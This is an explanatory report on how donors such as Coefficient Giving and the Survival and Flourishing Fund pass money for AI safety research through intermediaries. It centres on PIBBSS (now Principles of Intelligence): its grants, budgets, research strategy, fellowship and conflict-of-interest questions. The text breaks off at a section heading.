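# Organisations that fund, sponsor and start AI safety research groups: PrincInt and similar intermediaries

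## Why does money for AI safety research pass through intermediaries?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside AI companies and universities. The rest is done by small non-profits, groups of three or four people with no legal entity, and individuals between jobs. A handful of very rich donors supply much of the money for this remaining work, usually through intermediaries, which are organisations that turn donations into grants, salaries, programmes or administrative support. One of them is Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), a non-profit that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. It was formerly called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems.

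### One payment, from donor to researcher

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, give their money away through a foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, says in its introduction to an interview with Tuna that the foundation has no staff. Good Ventures works with Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that the couple co-founded and Tuna chairs. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and earlier grants still carry the old name.

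For example, Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to PIBBSS in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290, for a summer research fellowship for academics. PIBBSS then chose the academics. For the following summer, *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines* offered each fellow $4,000 a month for three months in London, or $12,000 in total, plus housing support. The 2025 rate may have differed.

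People at each stage make different decisions. Tuna and Moskovitz decide how much to give away and, broadly, for which causes. Coefficient Giving's staff decide which applicants to fund and how much to give them, such as $1.7 million for a fellowship for academics. PrincInt decides which academics, such as neuroscientists or economists, get a place and which mentor suits each of them. The fellow and mentor then decide together what to work on.

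Funders and intermediaries sometimes divide the decisions differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large funder, recommended $79,000 for algorithm design work at the Agent Foundations Field Network, with the charity Ashgro as the formal recipient, according to a copy of SFF's grants table on Longterm Wiki. SFF had already picked the project, and Ashgro only had to agree to host it. A funder can also choose the topic and let the intermediary choose the people. For example, Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a track that the foundation funds within the PIBBSS Fellowship for work on the risks of many AI systems interacting.

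PIBBSS has also received money from another intermediary. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a public comment, a donor using the grant platform Manifund explains a $25,000 grant. The donor reasons that PIBBSS mostly backs basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, and that this research might prove critical if more practical approaches to safety fail.

### What stands in the way of paying researchers directly

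The most obvious obstacle to funding researchers directly is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but if the figure is right, it comes to $15,000 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year, which is more than a summer fellow's whole stipend. A grantmaker moving that much money can't sensibly spend an afternoon deciding whether one biologist should get $12,000.

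Grant sizes reflect the same pressure. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside digest whose figures are often best guesses, counts 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, and 234 from Manifund, worth about $6 million. The average grant was therefore roughly $1.8 million from Coefficient Giving and $26,000 from Manifund. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, issued under its old name, Open Philanthropy, gave a typical range of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first had to submit a 300-word expression of interest. The funder aimed, without promising, to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal, which is quick for a foundation but slow for someone whose salary stops at the end of the month.

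Coefficient Giving could in principle solve its shortage of grantmaking staff by hiring, and it is trying to. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a shorter process in which a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. One grant of $10 million, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute, took 12 days from first conversation to approval. But Coefficient Giving seems to have used much of this speed for very large grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that its global catastrophic risk teams have ever made date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main limit and expects to keep refusing many good proposals, so someone else still has to make the decisions on small grants.

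An intermediary moves the work of judging applicants to people who may know the applicants better or have more time, but those people are scarce too. MATS, a large fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, now offers places to train people for this work. The fellows in its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* act as junior grantmakers on Coefficient Giving's technical team.

American tax law adds a second obstacle. A private foundation, typically a charity funded by one donor or family, may give an individual a grant for study, travel or similar purposes only if the Internal Revenue Service has approved its selection procedure in advance. The procedure must be objective and non-discriminatory. A foundation that pays without approval owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant under section 4945 of the tax code. Large foundations can get this approval, so the rule makes such grants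 harder but does not forbid them.

The rule for donor-advised funds is stricter. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. Under section 4966, the sponsoring charity must pay a 20 per cent tax on any grant from such an account to an individual, whatever its purpose. Grants to organisations that are not charities avoid the tax only if the purpose is charitable and the sponsoring charity supervises the spending and collects reports on it.

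Most American intermediaries are public charities, which face neither restriction on their ordinary grants. They can pay a researcher directly if the payment serves their charitable purpose and they keep records to show this. But if a foundation earmarks a grant for a named researcher and the charity passes it on without making its own decision, the tax authorities can treat the payment as the foundation's own grant to that person. The intermediary must therefore have the final say over who gets the money, which is one reason donors in these arrangements "recommend" grants rather than instruct the intermediary to make them.

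Some new research groups are not yet legal entities. Three researchers who agreed last month to work together, for example, have no bank account, payroll or charitable status. To get these, they must incorporate, find a board and apply to the tax authorities, which can take months, and a funder may want to see some work before they start that process. Open Philanthropy offered money for new research organisations in its 2025 call, but warned that they would face more checks and a higher bar. It also made every award conditional on legal checks before payment.

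Universities have everything such a group lacks, but they keep part of the money as indirect costs, and a common complaint is that they are slow. A department must approve and advertise a post before anyone can fill it, and a contracts office may negotiate the terms of each grant. The complaint is plausible, but figures for the delay are hard to find, so it deserves less weight than the other obstacles. Delay is evidently a problem for some groups, since the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, exists largely to hire people and buy things for university researchers. Others manage, and Open Philanthropy's call included start-up packages for academics opening a new lab.

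Each added intermediary also has drawbacks. It may charge a fee or delay money for weeks, and it is one more organisation that can close. For example, four AI companies and several philanthropic partners put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and the Meridian Institute managed it. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, took over the fund's management and reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects.

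### Four kinds of help

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to chosen people or organisations, called regrantors, who decide which projects to fund. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund's invitation to new participants, compares regrantors to part-time programme officers. The donor gets their judgement and contacts without having to start a foundation. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* suggests that regrantors spend five hours or more a month talking to grantees and writing up grants.

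In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project (the sponsee) that has no charitable status of its own. Castells Carrión (2026), in *As Fiscal Hosting Expands, What Philanthropy Should Know*, describes the sponsor as extending its legal and tax-exempt status to the project. According to *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, by Convergence Analysis, a charity that hosts several AI safety teams, the sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, enables the team to pay salaries and expenses, files returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

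Incubation means helping people found a research group by providing initial funding, staff, advice, a legal home, introductions to funders, or some mix of these. It overlaps with sponsorship because incubators often provide a legal home, but they also try to start groups that would not otherwise form. Large funders have begun to do this themselves. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find people who might found ambitious safety organisations.

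A fellowship is a paid research programme of fixed length with a mentor, a cohort and a project. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* advertises a typical one, PrincInt's first winter programme, which runs for about three months in Cape Town from November 2026. Applicants don't need to have a project already, because PrincInt helps to match them with mentors and develop a project during the interviews.

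The table gives the main activity of each of six organisations. The entry for Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, is based on *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, written by a member of the relevant team. The entry for Ashgro comes from a reader's comment on *Announcing SparkWell*.

| Organisation | Main activity in AI safety | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| PrincInt | Fellowship, with longer support for established researchers (affiliates) | Researchers and their mentors |
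| Manifund | Regranting, with fiscal sponsorship to carry the payments | Regrantors, who then choose projects |
| Rethink Priorities | Fiscal sponsorship and operations support, through its Special Projects team | Projects to host |
| Ashgro | Fiscal sponsorship and operations support | Projects to host |
| Catalyze Impact | Incubation | Founders and early teams |
| MATS | Fellowship | Fellows, together with mentors |

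The boundaries between intermediaries' roles are loose in practice. The homepage of Principles of Intelligence advertises a fellowship, an affiliate programme and a six-week mathematics residency. It doesn't advertise a regranting or sponsorship scheme, but an organisation can help a new group without having a named programme for it.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is far larger than any other source of money for AI safety research. By its own figures, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its giving to all causes passed $1 billion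 in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its chief executive's letter on its website. It has more donors than it used to, but most of its money still comes from the couple behind Good Ventures.

By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and uses outside judges called Recommenders. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve Recommenders in three tracks, named Main, Fairness and Freedom. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million. An outside count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), puts the total at $34.33 million and assigns about $29 million of it to AI. For 2026, SFF estimates $20 million to $40 million, with recommendations to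 follow through the autumn.

The figures for the next two funds are much less certain. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its 2025 giving at $10 million, but notes that the fund has raised $30 million over three years and has not reported how much it has paid out. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so it is the closest to the researchers whom large funders find hard to reach. Its estimated total for 2025 is $3 million. It has paid out more in the past, but it has not published a payout report for a long time and is now in transition, so payments may be late.

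The UK government also funds AI safety research. Its AI Security Institute, which tests and studies advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The fund is usually reported to have £27 million and a first group of 60 grantees, but both figures are less certain than the totals that Coefficient Giving and SFF publish about themselves.

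Adding these sums would overstate the total, because the same dollar can be counted twice. For instance, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and both would count them. A list of funders can also overstate how much independent support an organisation has. PrincInt lists four funders (Open Philanthropy, SFF, AISTOF and the Cooperative AI Foundation), which is better than one, but funders who read the same forums and ask the same advisers do not always decide independently.

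### Telling help from luck

It is harder to establish whether an intermediary does any good than to trace where its money went. This requires estimating the counterfactual effect of its support, which is the difference between what happened with the support and what would have happened without it. Suppose a neighbour drives you to the station and you catch your train. If a bus would have got you there in time, the lift saved you only the bus fare. If there was no bus, you would have missed the train without the lift. You caught the train in both cases, so a record of trains caught would not show how much the lift helped.

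A selection effect is a good result that comes from choosing people or projects that would have done well anyway. A running club that admits only people who can already run ten kilometres in forty minutes will win a lot of races whether or not its coach is any good. Judging the coach would require comparing the club's members with equally fast runners who did not join.

PrincInt reports on its homepage that 73 of its alumni have gone on to posts in government, AI safety labs and universities. Some may owe their posts to the fellowship, but others were good enough to win a place in a competitive programme and might have got similar posts without it, perhaps a year later. The effect of a grant is hard to judge for the same reason. If a regrantor backs a project that Coefficient Giving would have backed two months later, the grant adds two months of work, though that may still matter a great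 deal to a researcher who is about to run out of rent money.

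## How did PIBBSS grow from a summer fellowship into PrincInt?

Nora Ammann and a co-founder known as TJ started PIBBSS in 2021. They hoped to bring ideas and people into AI safety from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature. For example, ants find short routes to food although no ant has a map. A biologist who can explain how they do it may have methods that also work on a neural network, which nobody programmed line by line either. In its fellowship description, PIBBSS (2023) said it aimed to support research on such parallels and use the results to design beneficial AI.

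### Growth from 2021 to 2026

PIBBSS first ran the fellowship in 2022 and repeated it in 2023 and 2024, with retreats and other gatherings in Prague, Oxford and San Francisco. By 2024 it had supported about 50 researchers for three months each and held more than 15 events, including a five-day workshop for AI safety researchers and physicists who study information. PrincInt now reports that 73 alumni have found posts. That may be nearly everyone who has taken part, since another cohort of about 20 in 2025 would bring the total close to that number.

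PIBBSS added the affiliate programme in January 2024 and had six affiliates later that year. Ammann stopped running the organisation in spring 2024. She became a technical specialist on the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and stayed on as president of PIBBSS's board. Lucas Teixeira, who had worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, took charge of research. Dušan Nešić, who had led operations since autumn 2022, ran the rest. That summer's fellowship moved to a shared office for AI safety researchers in London and had its own director. PIBBSS dropped the closing retreat for lack of money, and said afterwards that it had underestimated how much the retreat mattered.

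PIBBSS most likely changed its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) during 2025, though it does not seem to have published a dated announcement. It still used the old name when it invited applications in January 2025, and Good Ventures used it for grants awarded that April. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the applicant as PIBBSS but the charity receiving the money as Principles of Intelligence. In a recruitment post with deadlines in January 2026, PrincInt described itself as "formerly PIBBSS".

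Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) now has its own research division. In early 2026 it advertised for engineers and scientists to work on what it calls ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which involves examining a neural network's internal parts to work out how it reaches its answers. The division was hurrying to finish papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Its topics were new ways to take existing models apart, uses for interpretability tools during training, and network designs that would be easier to understand from the start.

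In the same post, PrincInt looked for a director to run the fellowship, which now has summer and winter rounds. It also looked for a manager to supervise its own fellows and those of Iliad, a partner that teaches technical alignment. PrincInt offers postdoctoral positions jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) supported PIBBSS, another charity, Epistea, received the money on its behalf. Within three years, PrincInt was receiving its own grants and hosting other people's projects. By July 2026 it needed administrators. The newsletter *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP* listed vacancies there in finance, compliance, events, communications and executive support, but none in research. In the finance advertisement, PrincInt explained that it "fiscally sponsors researchers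 in the U.S. and U.K." and has a legal entity in each country.

### Income, grant by grant

The grants that funders have confirmed were small until 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the summer fellowship, which Good Ventures dates to March 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added general support in the second half of that year. In 2024 one donor gave $25,000 through Manifund.

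The next two awards were much larger, but most of SFF's was conditional. SFF recommended $1,014,000, the eighth-largest sum in its 2025 list. Of this, $20,000 was an advance grant and $994,000 was a matching pledge, under which SFF would pay one dollar for every dollar PrincInt raised elsewhere by 30 June 2026. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge got a boost in SFF's evaluation, because the algorithm counted the outside money the pledge might attract. There appears to be no public record of how much of the pledge PrincInt eventually claimed.

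| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship for academics |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | General support, received through Epistea |
| 2024 | Individual donor, through Manifund | $25,000 | PIBBSS's funding request on the platform |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy, as listed by Good Ventures | $1,686,290 in three grants | Summer fellowship for academics |
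| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | General support, awarded in advance |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $994,000 | General support, if others gave as much |

The list is incomplete. PIBBSS thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute for supporting the 2024 fellowship, but gave no amounts. It is also unclear when the Long-Term Future Fund first gave PIBBSS money, or how much. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, but 52 recipients asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so a grant to PIBBSS could be missing.

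Without the matching pledge, the confirmed grants come to about $2.16 million, and Open Philanthropy provided 89 per cent of that. If PrincInt claimed the whole pledge, Open Philanthropy's share is 61 per cent. PrincInt therefore depends more on its largest donor than its list of four funders suggests. Both of Open Philanthropy's awards were for the fellowship, and Good Ventures files the 2025 grants under capacity building, the funder's programme for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks. No confirmed grant is specifically for the research division.

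SFF's support also depended on a few people. All but $12,000 came from the three Recommenders in its Freedom Track, and SFF calculates that an average of all its Recommenders would have given PIBBSS nothing. SFF's method favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, so it wouldn't consider this a failing. But PrincInt could lose most of this support if one or two Recommenders changed.

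### Three budgets and what they would buy

PIBBSS published three budgets in a funding request that it posted on Manifund in 2024 and later updated. The budgets cover different lengths of time as well as different amounts of work, so the last column gives the cost per year.

| Budget | Period | Technical staff | Fellowship | Reading groups per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 fellows | 2 | $1.2 million |
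| $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 fellows | 3 | $2 million |
| $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 20 fellows, for two years | 5 | $2.55 million |

The two larger budgets also include hiring someone to lead the fellowship. The middle budget would double the fellowship and add three technical staff compared with the smallest. The largest would add only one more technical staff member, and most of the extra money would pay for another six months of operations and another round of fellows.

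PIBBSS had reason to want funding that lasted longer. Its two confirmed grants in 2023 came to $425,000, about a third of the smallest budget. After the 2024 fellowship, it would not open applications for 2025 until it had the money. Gavin Leech, who disclosed that he has volunteered on its admissions team, commented on the request that PIBBSS usually has less than a year's money in hand even though it makes long-term bets. A researcher who leaves a university post for a two-year project takes a risk if the host can promise only nine months' pay.

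The 2025 awards eased the shortage, but how much depends on the matching pledge. Open Philanthropy's three grants and SFF's advance come to $1.7 million, more than the smallest budget. If outside donors matched the whole pledge, their money and SFF's would bring the total to as much as $3.7 million, above the middle budget. But only SFF's money and the matching donations could freely go to the technical staff, who account for much of the cost.

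The fellowship is better funded. PIBBSS estimated that each additional fellow costs about $30,000, so a cohort of 20 would cost about $600,000. Open Philanthropy's $1.69 million is nearly three times that, so it either covers more than one summer or also pays for a good deal of staff time and office space.

### The research strategy

PIBBSS observes that engineers can build powerful AI systems without being able to predict how they will behave. It compares this to early bridge building, when builders worked by trial and error and many bridges collapsed. Modern engineers can say how likely a bridge is to fail under a given load, and PIBBSS wants safety claims about AI to be equally precise. It doubts that computer science can achieve this alone, and compares the problem to vaccine safety, which required immunologists, microbiologists and epidemiologists.

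PIBBSS's strategy begins with finding researchers, from mid-PhD students to full professors, whose expertise bears on a problem that few people in AI safety are working on. It then introduces them to the field and helps them choose a problem, partly so that they don't pursue an idea that people who know the field would recognise as a dead end.

Experienced theorists often get stuck at the next stage because they have never run experiments on AI models, so PIBBSS pairs them with machine learning engineers who show them how to write code that others can reuse and check. Fellows also have a mentor who works on AI safety. If a line of work looks promising, PIBBSS can support the researcher for longer as an affiliate.

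The best-known PIBBSS affiliate is Adam Shai, who had been a neuroscientist at Stanford. He studied language models using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how systems store the information they need for prediction. PIBBSS says its engineering help significantly improved his experiments. Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex, and took on students at MATS, so recruiting one senior person also produced a new mentor. PIBBSS was probably not his only backer, since SFF's 2023 list includes a $75,500 grant from its sister programme, Lightspeed Grants, for "Shai Interpretability Research".

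The strategy also depends on choosing work that others neglect, and PIBBSS explains its choices by comparing itself with two camps. It agrees with the theorists, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that safety will require new concepts. But it expects experiments on current models, which the theorists have traditionally relied on less, to help produce those concepts.

PIBBSS likes quick experiments, as do the researchers who test and modify current models. But it thinks that testing only a model's outputs can't establish safety, and that interpretability researchers too readily accept a plausible label for part of a network without trying hard to prove it wrong. It leaves methods for training models to behave well mostly to AI companies, which it expects to spend heavily on them anyway.

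PIBBSS sees two routes to an AI system that is safe by design. One is to build in limits so that the system can act only in ways its designers have specified as safe. Ammann's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency pursues this route. PIBBSS chose the other, which is to understand trained systems so well that their developers can predict, with justified confidence, what the systems will do.

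### Ryan Kidd's case for funding it, and his doubts

The $25,000 on Manifund came from Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, which is larger than PIBBSS and competes with it for applicants and donors. Kidd thought MATS had the better strategy overall. But about half the research MATS supports is applied, and AI companies do a lot more applied research, so he thought somebody should fund the speculative work that others neglect. That work could matter most if AI improves very suddenly, or if the common plan to have early AI systems help solve the safety problem fails.

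He also argued that PIBBSS trains Connectors, while MATS does not. Connectors is MATS's term for researchers who link theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. He estimated that they take 12 to 24 months to develop, but MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to suit its existing mentors' interests. This is a good argument for the affiliate programme, which usually lasts six to twelve months, but a weaker one for the fellowship, which at three months is only slightly longer than MATS without the extension.

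Kidd worried mainly that PIBBSS might be drifting towards mainstream interpretability, where money is easier to find, and urged it to "embrace the weird". His worry is partly supported by the review of the 2024 fellowship, in which PIBBSS planned to restore the balance between technical and theoretical work in later cohorts. The interpretability division of 2026 adds support, because its advertised work includes sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features. But the fellowship still recruits ecologists, philosophers and political theorists, and the division would be consistent with what PIBBSS said in 2024 if it tested interpretability claims more severely than others do.

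Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. He knew how hard MATS found selection, so he asked PIBBSS to publish its methods so that others could comment. He also thought his donation made little difference to an organisation with such a large budget. He gave the minimum the project needed on Manifund to keep it open while other donors considered it.

Kidd declared no conflict of interest. He had met Nešić and respected him, but hardly knew Teixeira. He said he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts, and he suggested that PIBBSS could supply that expertise. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wrote that he was generally deferring to Kidd, so the grant depended heavily on PIBBSS's own judgement of its research. Kidd did name three results that impressed him: Shai's work, Martín Soto's work on decision theory, and Gabriel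 Weil's proposal to use tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to make AI companies liable for the risks they create.

### Could the research arrive too late?

Bridge engineering took a couple of hundred years to become reliable, but PIBBSS expects to have far less time. In 2024 it gave substantial weight to the possibility that AI with general, superhuman abilities would arrive within about 3 to 15 years, between 2027 and 2039. A physicist who joins this year may need two years to find a good question and several more to answer it. If the early end of the range is right, the money might do more good if spent on methods that AI companies can use on their next model.

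PIBBSS replies that a mature science of AI would be useful whether change is fast or slow. In the fast case, a "sharp left turn", the abilities of AI systems jump so suddenly that existing safety methods stop working. Developers would then have to get a system right on the first critical attempt, and would need a tested theory to know whether they had. In the slow case, people gradually hand over more decisions to many AI systems, and harm accumulates in economies and institutions. Developers would still need to know how those systems behave, and economists and political scientists would have more to contribute.

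The reply is sound, but it addresses how fast the change happens, when the objection was about its date. A science that is ready in 2040 would not help with a sudden jump in 2028, and would help little with a gradual transition that ends in 2032. PIBBSS's strategy makes most sense if dangerous AI arrives late and then improves suddenly, because researchers would have time to develop the theory beforehand and nobody would have time to learn from mistakes afterwards. Kidd's argument has the same gap, since some of the scenarios in which he thinks basic research would be critical may also leave the least time to do it.

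The way PIBBSS works is a better answer than the argument about speed. It recruits people who have already spent ten years learning their field, gives them engineers, and asks them to test ideas on current models. Shai's group had experimental results within a year or so, and Weil published a legal proposal that lawmakers could use without any advance in the science of AI. Such cases make it reasonable to spend a small part of the field's money this way, though nobody can yet show that the mature science PIBBSS wants will exist in time.

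### What PrincInt publishes about regranting

PrincInt distributes money in at least two ways. It pays stipends to the fellows and affiliates it selects, and it administers money for its fiscal sponsees, usually after a donor has decided to support them. Regranting to outside projects would be a third.

There is very little public information about whether Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) regrants money. It doesn't mention regranting on its homepage or in its 2026 job advertisements, although the advertisements cover grant reports, restricted funds and sponsees. PrincInt may regrant privately, or in such small amounts that it has never called it a programme.

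PrincInt does not appear to have published the recipients, amounts, dates or original donors of its regrants. A donor would need this information to judge its regranting. There also seems to be no public account of who makes the decisions, what criteria they use, whether PrincInt keeps a fee, or whether its own fellows, affiliates and sponsees can apply. Manifund, by contrast, posts individual grants with the regrantor's reasons, which is why Kidd's doubts about PIBBSS are public.

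Tax filings may eventually fill part of the gap. The finance advertisement lists familiarity with Form 990, the annual return that American non-profits file, among the qualifications. On this form, a charity must name the American organisations to which it makes substantial grants and give the amounts. However, the returns appear many months after the year ends, and they give only totals for grants to individuals, without names. They also don't record which applicants the charity turned down.

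### Research, hosting and grants in one organisation

If a donor gave PrincInt $500,000 for interpretability research and let its staff choose the recipient, they could spend it on their own division, give it to a group that PrincInt hosts, or send it to an unconnected team at a university. Their colleagues' salaries may depend on the first option. PrincInt would also earn something from the second if it charges sponsees a percentage of their income, as fiscal sponsors commonly do. The staff could therefore have a financial reason to pass over the university team even if it had the best proposal.

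This can affect the decision even when staff are honest, because they know their own colleagues and sponsees well and can easily mistake familiarity for quality. PrincInt also learns a lot about groups that may compete with its research division. Sponsees show it their budgets and fellows discuss unfinished ideas with its staff, and they may all apply to the same few funders. A sponsee may also hesitate to criticise an organisation that runs its payroll.

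The ties extend to the board. In 2024 its members included Weil, a former fellow; Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus, a research group that SFF also funds; and Ben Goldhaber, who ran FAR Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers. Their knowledge of the field is useful to a small organisation, but they would have to recuse themselves fairly often if PrincInt were deciding on grants to their colleagues.

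Other organisations manage conflicts like these by having staff declare their interests and take no part in decisions that involve them. They also have outsiders decide on any application from an in-house team or a sponsee, and they account for each project's money separately. Donors on Manifund already declare their interests, as Leech did when he mentioned his work on PIBBSS's admissions.

PrincInt's published rules mostly concern how people spend money after a grant has been made. In July 2026 it advertised for a compliance manager to check that sponsees' spending, travel and reports comply with the law, grant terms and donors' policies. The finance specialist, the only person in the finance team, would track budgets by funder, improve internal controls and deal with external auditors. Neither advertisement mentions conflicts of interest or who would decide between an in-house project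 and an outside one. Job advertisements rarely do, and PrincInt may have an internal policy. But an external audit would not show a donor how PrincInt handles such conflicts, because auditors check whether money was spent as its terms allowed, and all three choices in the $500,000 example would pass.

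## What does a research fellowship provide, and what does it cost?

Most of PrincInt's confirmed funding is for the PIBBSS Fellowship, which takes about 20 researchers in each round. In 2026 the fellowship began running twice a year, from June to September in London and from November to February in Cape Town.

### From application to symposium

Applicants for the Cape Town round had to send PIBBSS a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words by 20 July 2026, and could include samples of earlier work. Three interview stages follow, in which applicants discuss their interests, develop a project proposal and find a mentor. PIBBSS promised final decisions by mid-September, so fellows had at least six weeks to arrange leave and travel. Fellows in London had longer to plan, because PrincInt closed applications on 14 January for a June start.

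Some of the research planning therefore happens before PIBBSS accepts anyone. An ecologist who studies how species share a habitat, for example, might wonder whether groups of AI agents settle into similar patterns. By the last interview, she would need a question she can answer in three months and a mentor interested in the answer. The staff probably learn more from these interviews than they would from a CV, but the interviews take a lot of time and may favour people who talk fluently about half-formed ideas.

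The fellowship is mainly for PhD students and postdocs, in subjects from neuroscience to media studies. PIBBSS will consider anyone with comparable research experience, from any country. After the first round, in 2022, it found that fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure, so it became more cautious about inexperienced applicants. The average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of experience, according to a review by Principles of Intelligence.

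Fellows begin with a retreat of several days. In 2022 the retreat was outside Oxford and followed a six-week reading group on AI risk. It included introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The fellows' job is to find parallels between natural and artificial systems, and another session covered how to tell real parallels from misleading ones.

After the retreat, fellows work in a shared office and attend talks by other researchers. They now spend more of the programme together than they used to. Working from the Prague office was optional in 2022, and in 2023 everyone spent the second half of the fellowship there. Since 2024 fellows have spent the whole three months in one city. The 2023 organisers thought being together had helped the fellows' research and motivation, and one fellow reported writing most of a paper of more than 70 pages during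 about six weeks in Prague.

The Cape Town round will end with another retreat and a symposium where fellows present their work. PIBBSS first held the symposium in 2023, with about 170 visitors. It added the event because it was disappointed by how little the first cohort had written up by the end of the summer, which it blamed partly on academic careers rewarding papers. Papers take longer than blog posts, so other researchers wait longer to see and criticise the ideas.

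Fellows in Cape Town will get $3,000 a month, plus accommodation, meals at the office on working days and one return flight. The monthly payment is $1,000 less than in London but the same as in 2022. PIBBSS also offers letters to support short-term visa applications.

### What a research manager does

A mentor advises on the science, and a staff research manager helps the fellow plan the work and finish it on time. In *About my job*, a senior research manager at MATS describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They discuss recent results, look for weaknesses in the fellow's proposals, plan the next experiments and set goals for the coming week. They also work out what to ask the mentor, which saves time when the mentor has a full-time job at an AI company. The manager checks on the fellow's well-being too.

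PIBBSS has supported its fellows differently from year to year. In 2022 it held weekly check-ins and gave some fellows more individual help than others. In 2023 two organisers, together equivalent to one and a half full-time staff, met fellows occasionally and commented on their drafts. Principles of Intelligence wanted its research manager for summer 2026 to work in London and know enough mathematics and machine learning to supervise the fellows. It doesn't seem to have published how often that manager meets each fellow.

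The 2023 organisers also asked fellows for written reports at the start, middle and end. Each report covered the goal, the plan, how the work might reduce the risk from AI, and any progress so far. It also included a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines the project has failed and lists the likely reasons. The ecologist might write that her AI agents could behave too erratically to show any stable pattern. If her first few experiments confirm this, she can switch to simpler agents in week three instead of discovering the problem in week ten.

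Narrowing a project can also mean choosing one from several. In 2023, one mentor began with only a general enthusiasm for the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned this into several possible projects, picked one of the most promising and carried it out. In their meetings, the fellow mostly reported what he had found that week, and the mentor encouraged him and suggested people to talk to.

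PIBBSS does not appear to have a published rule for dropping a project that is going badly, so the fellow and mentor probably decide. The fellowship lasts only three months, which leaves little time to start again. LASR Labs, a London programme whose participants work in small teams, deals with this by setting aside the first week for choosing projects. Participants examine and criticise a few proposed projects and state their preferences, and the staff then form the teams.

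PIBBSS believes the reports increased the amount and improved the quality of its fellows' written work. But it introduced them in the same year as the symposium and the six-week residency, and that year's fellows were more experienced. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. MATS has made its equivalent more formal. In winter 2023–24, it adopted research management, and each of its 63 participants wrote a research plan and gave a presentation. MATS alumni marked the plans, and MATS reported a median score of 76 out of 100. The marks may help participants see which plans need work, but they don't show how the same people would have done without a manager.

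### Why theorists need engineers

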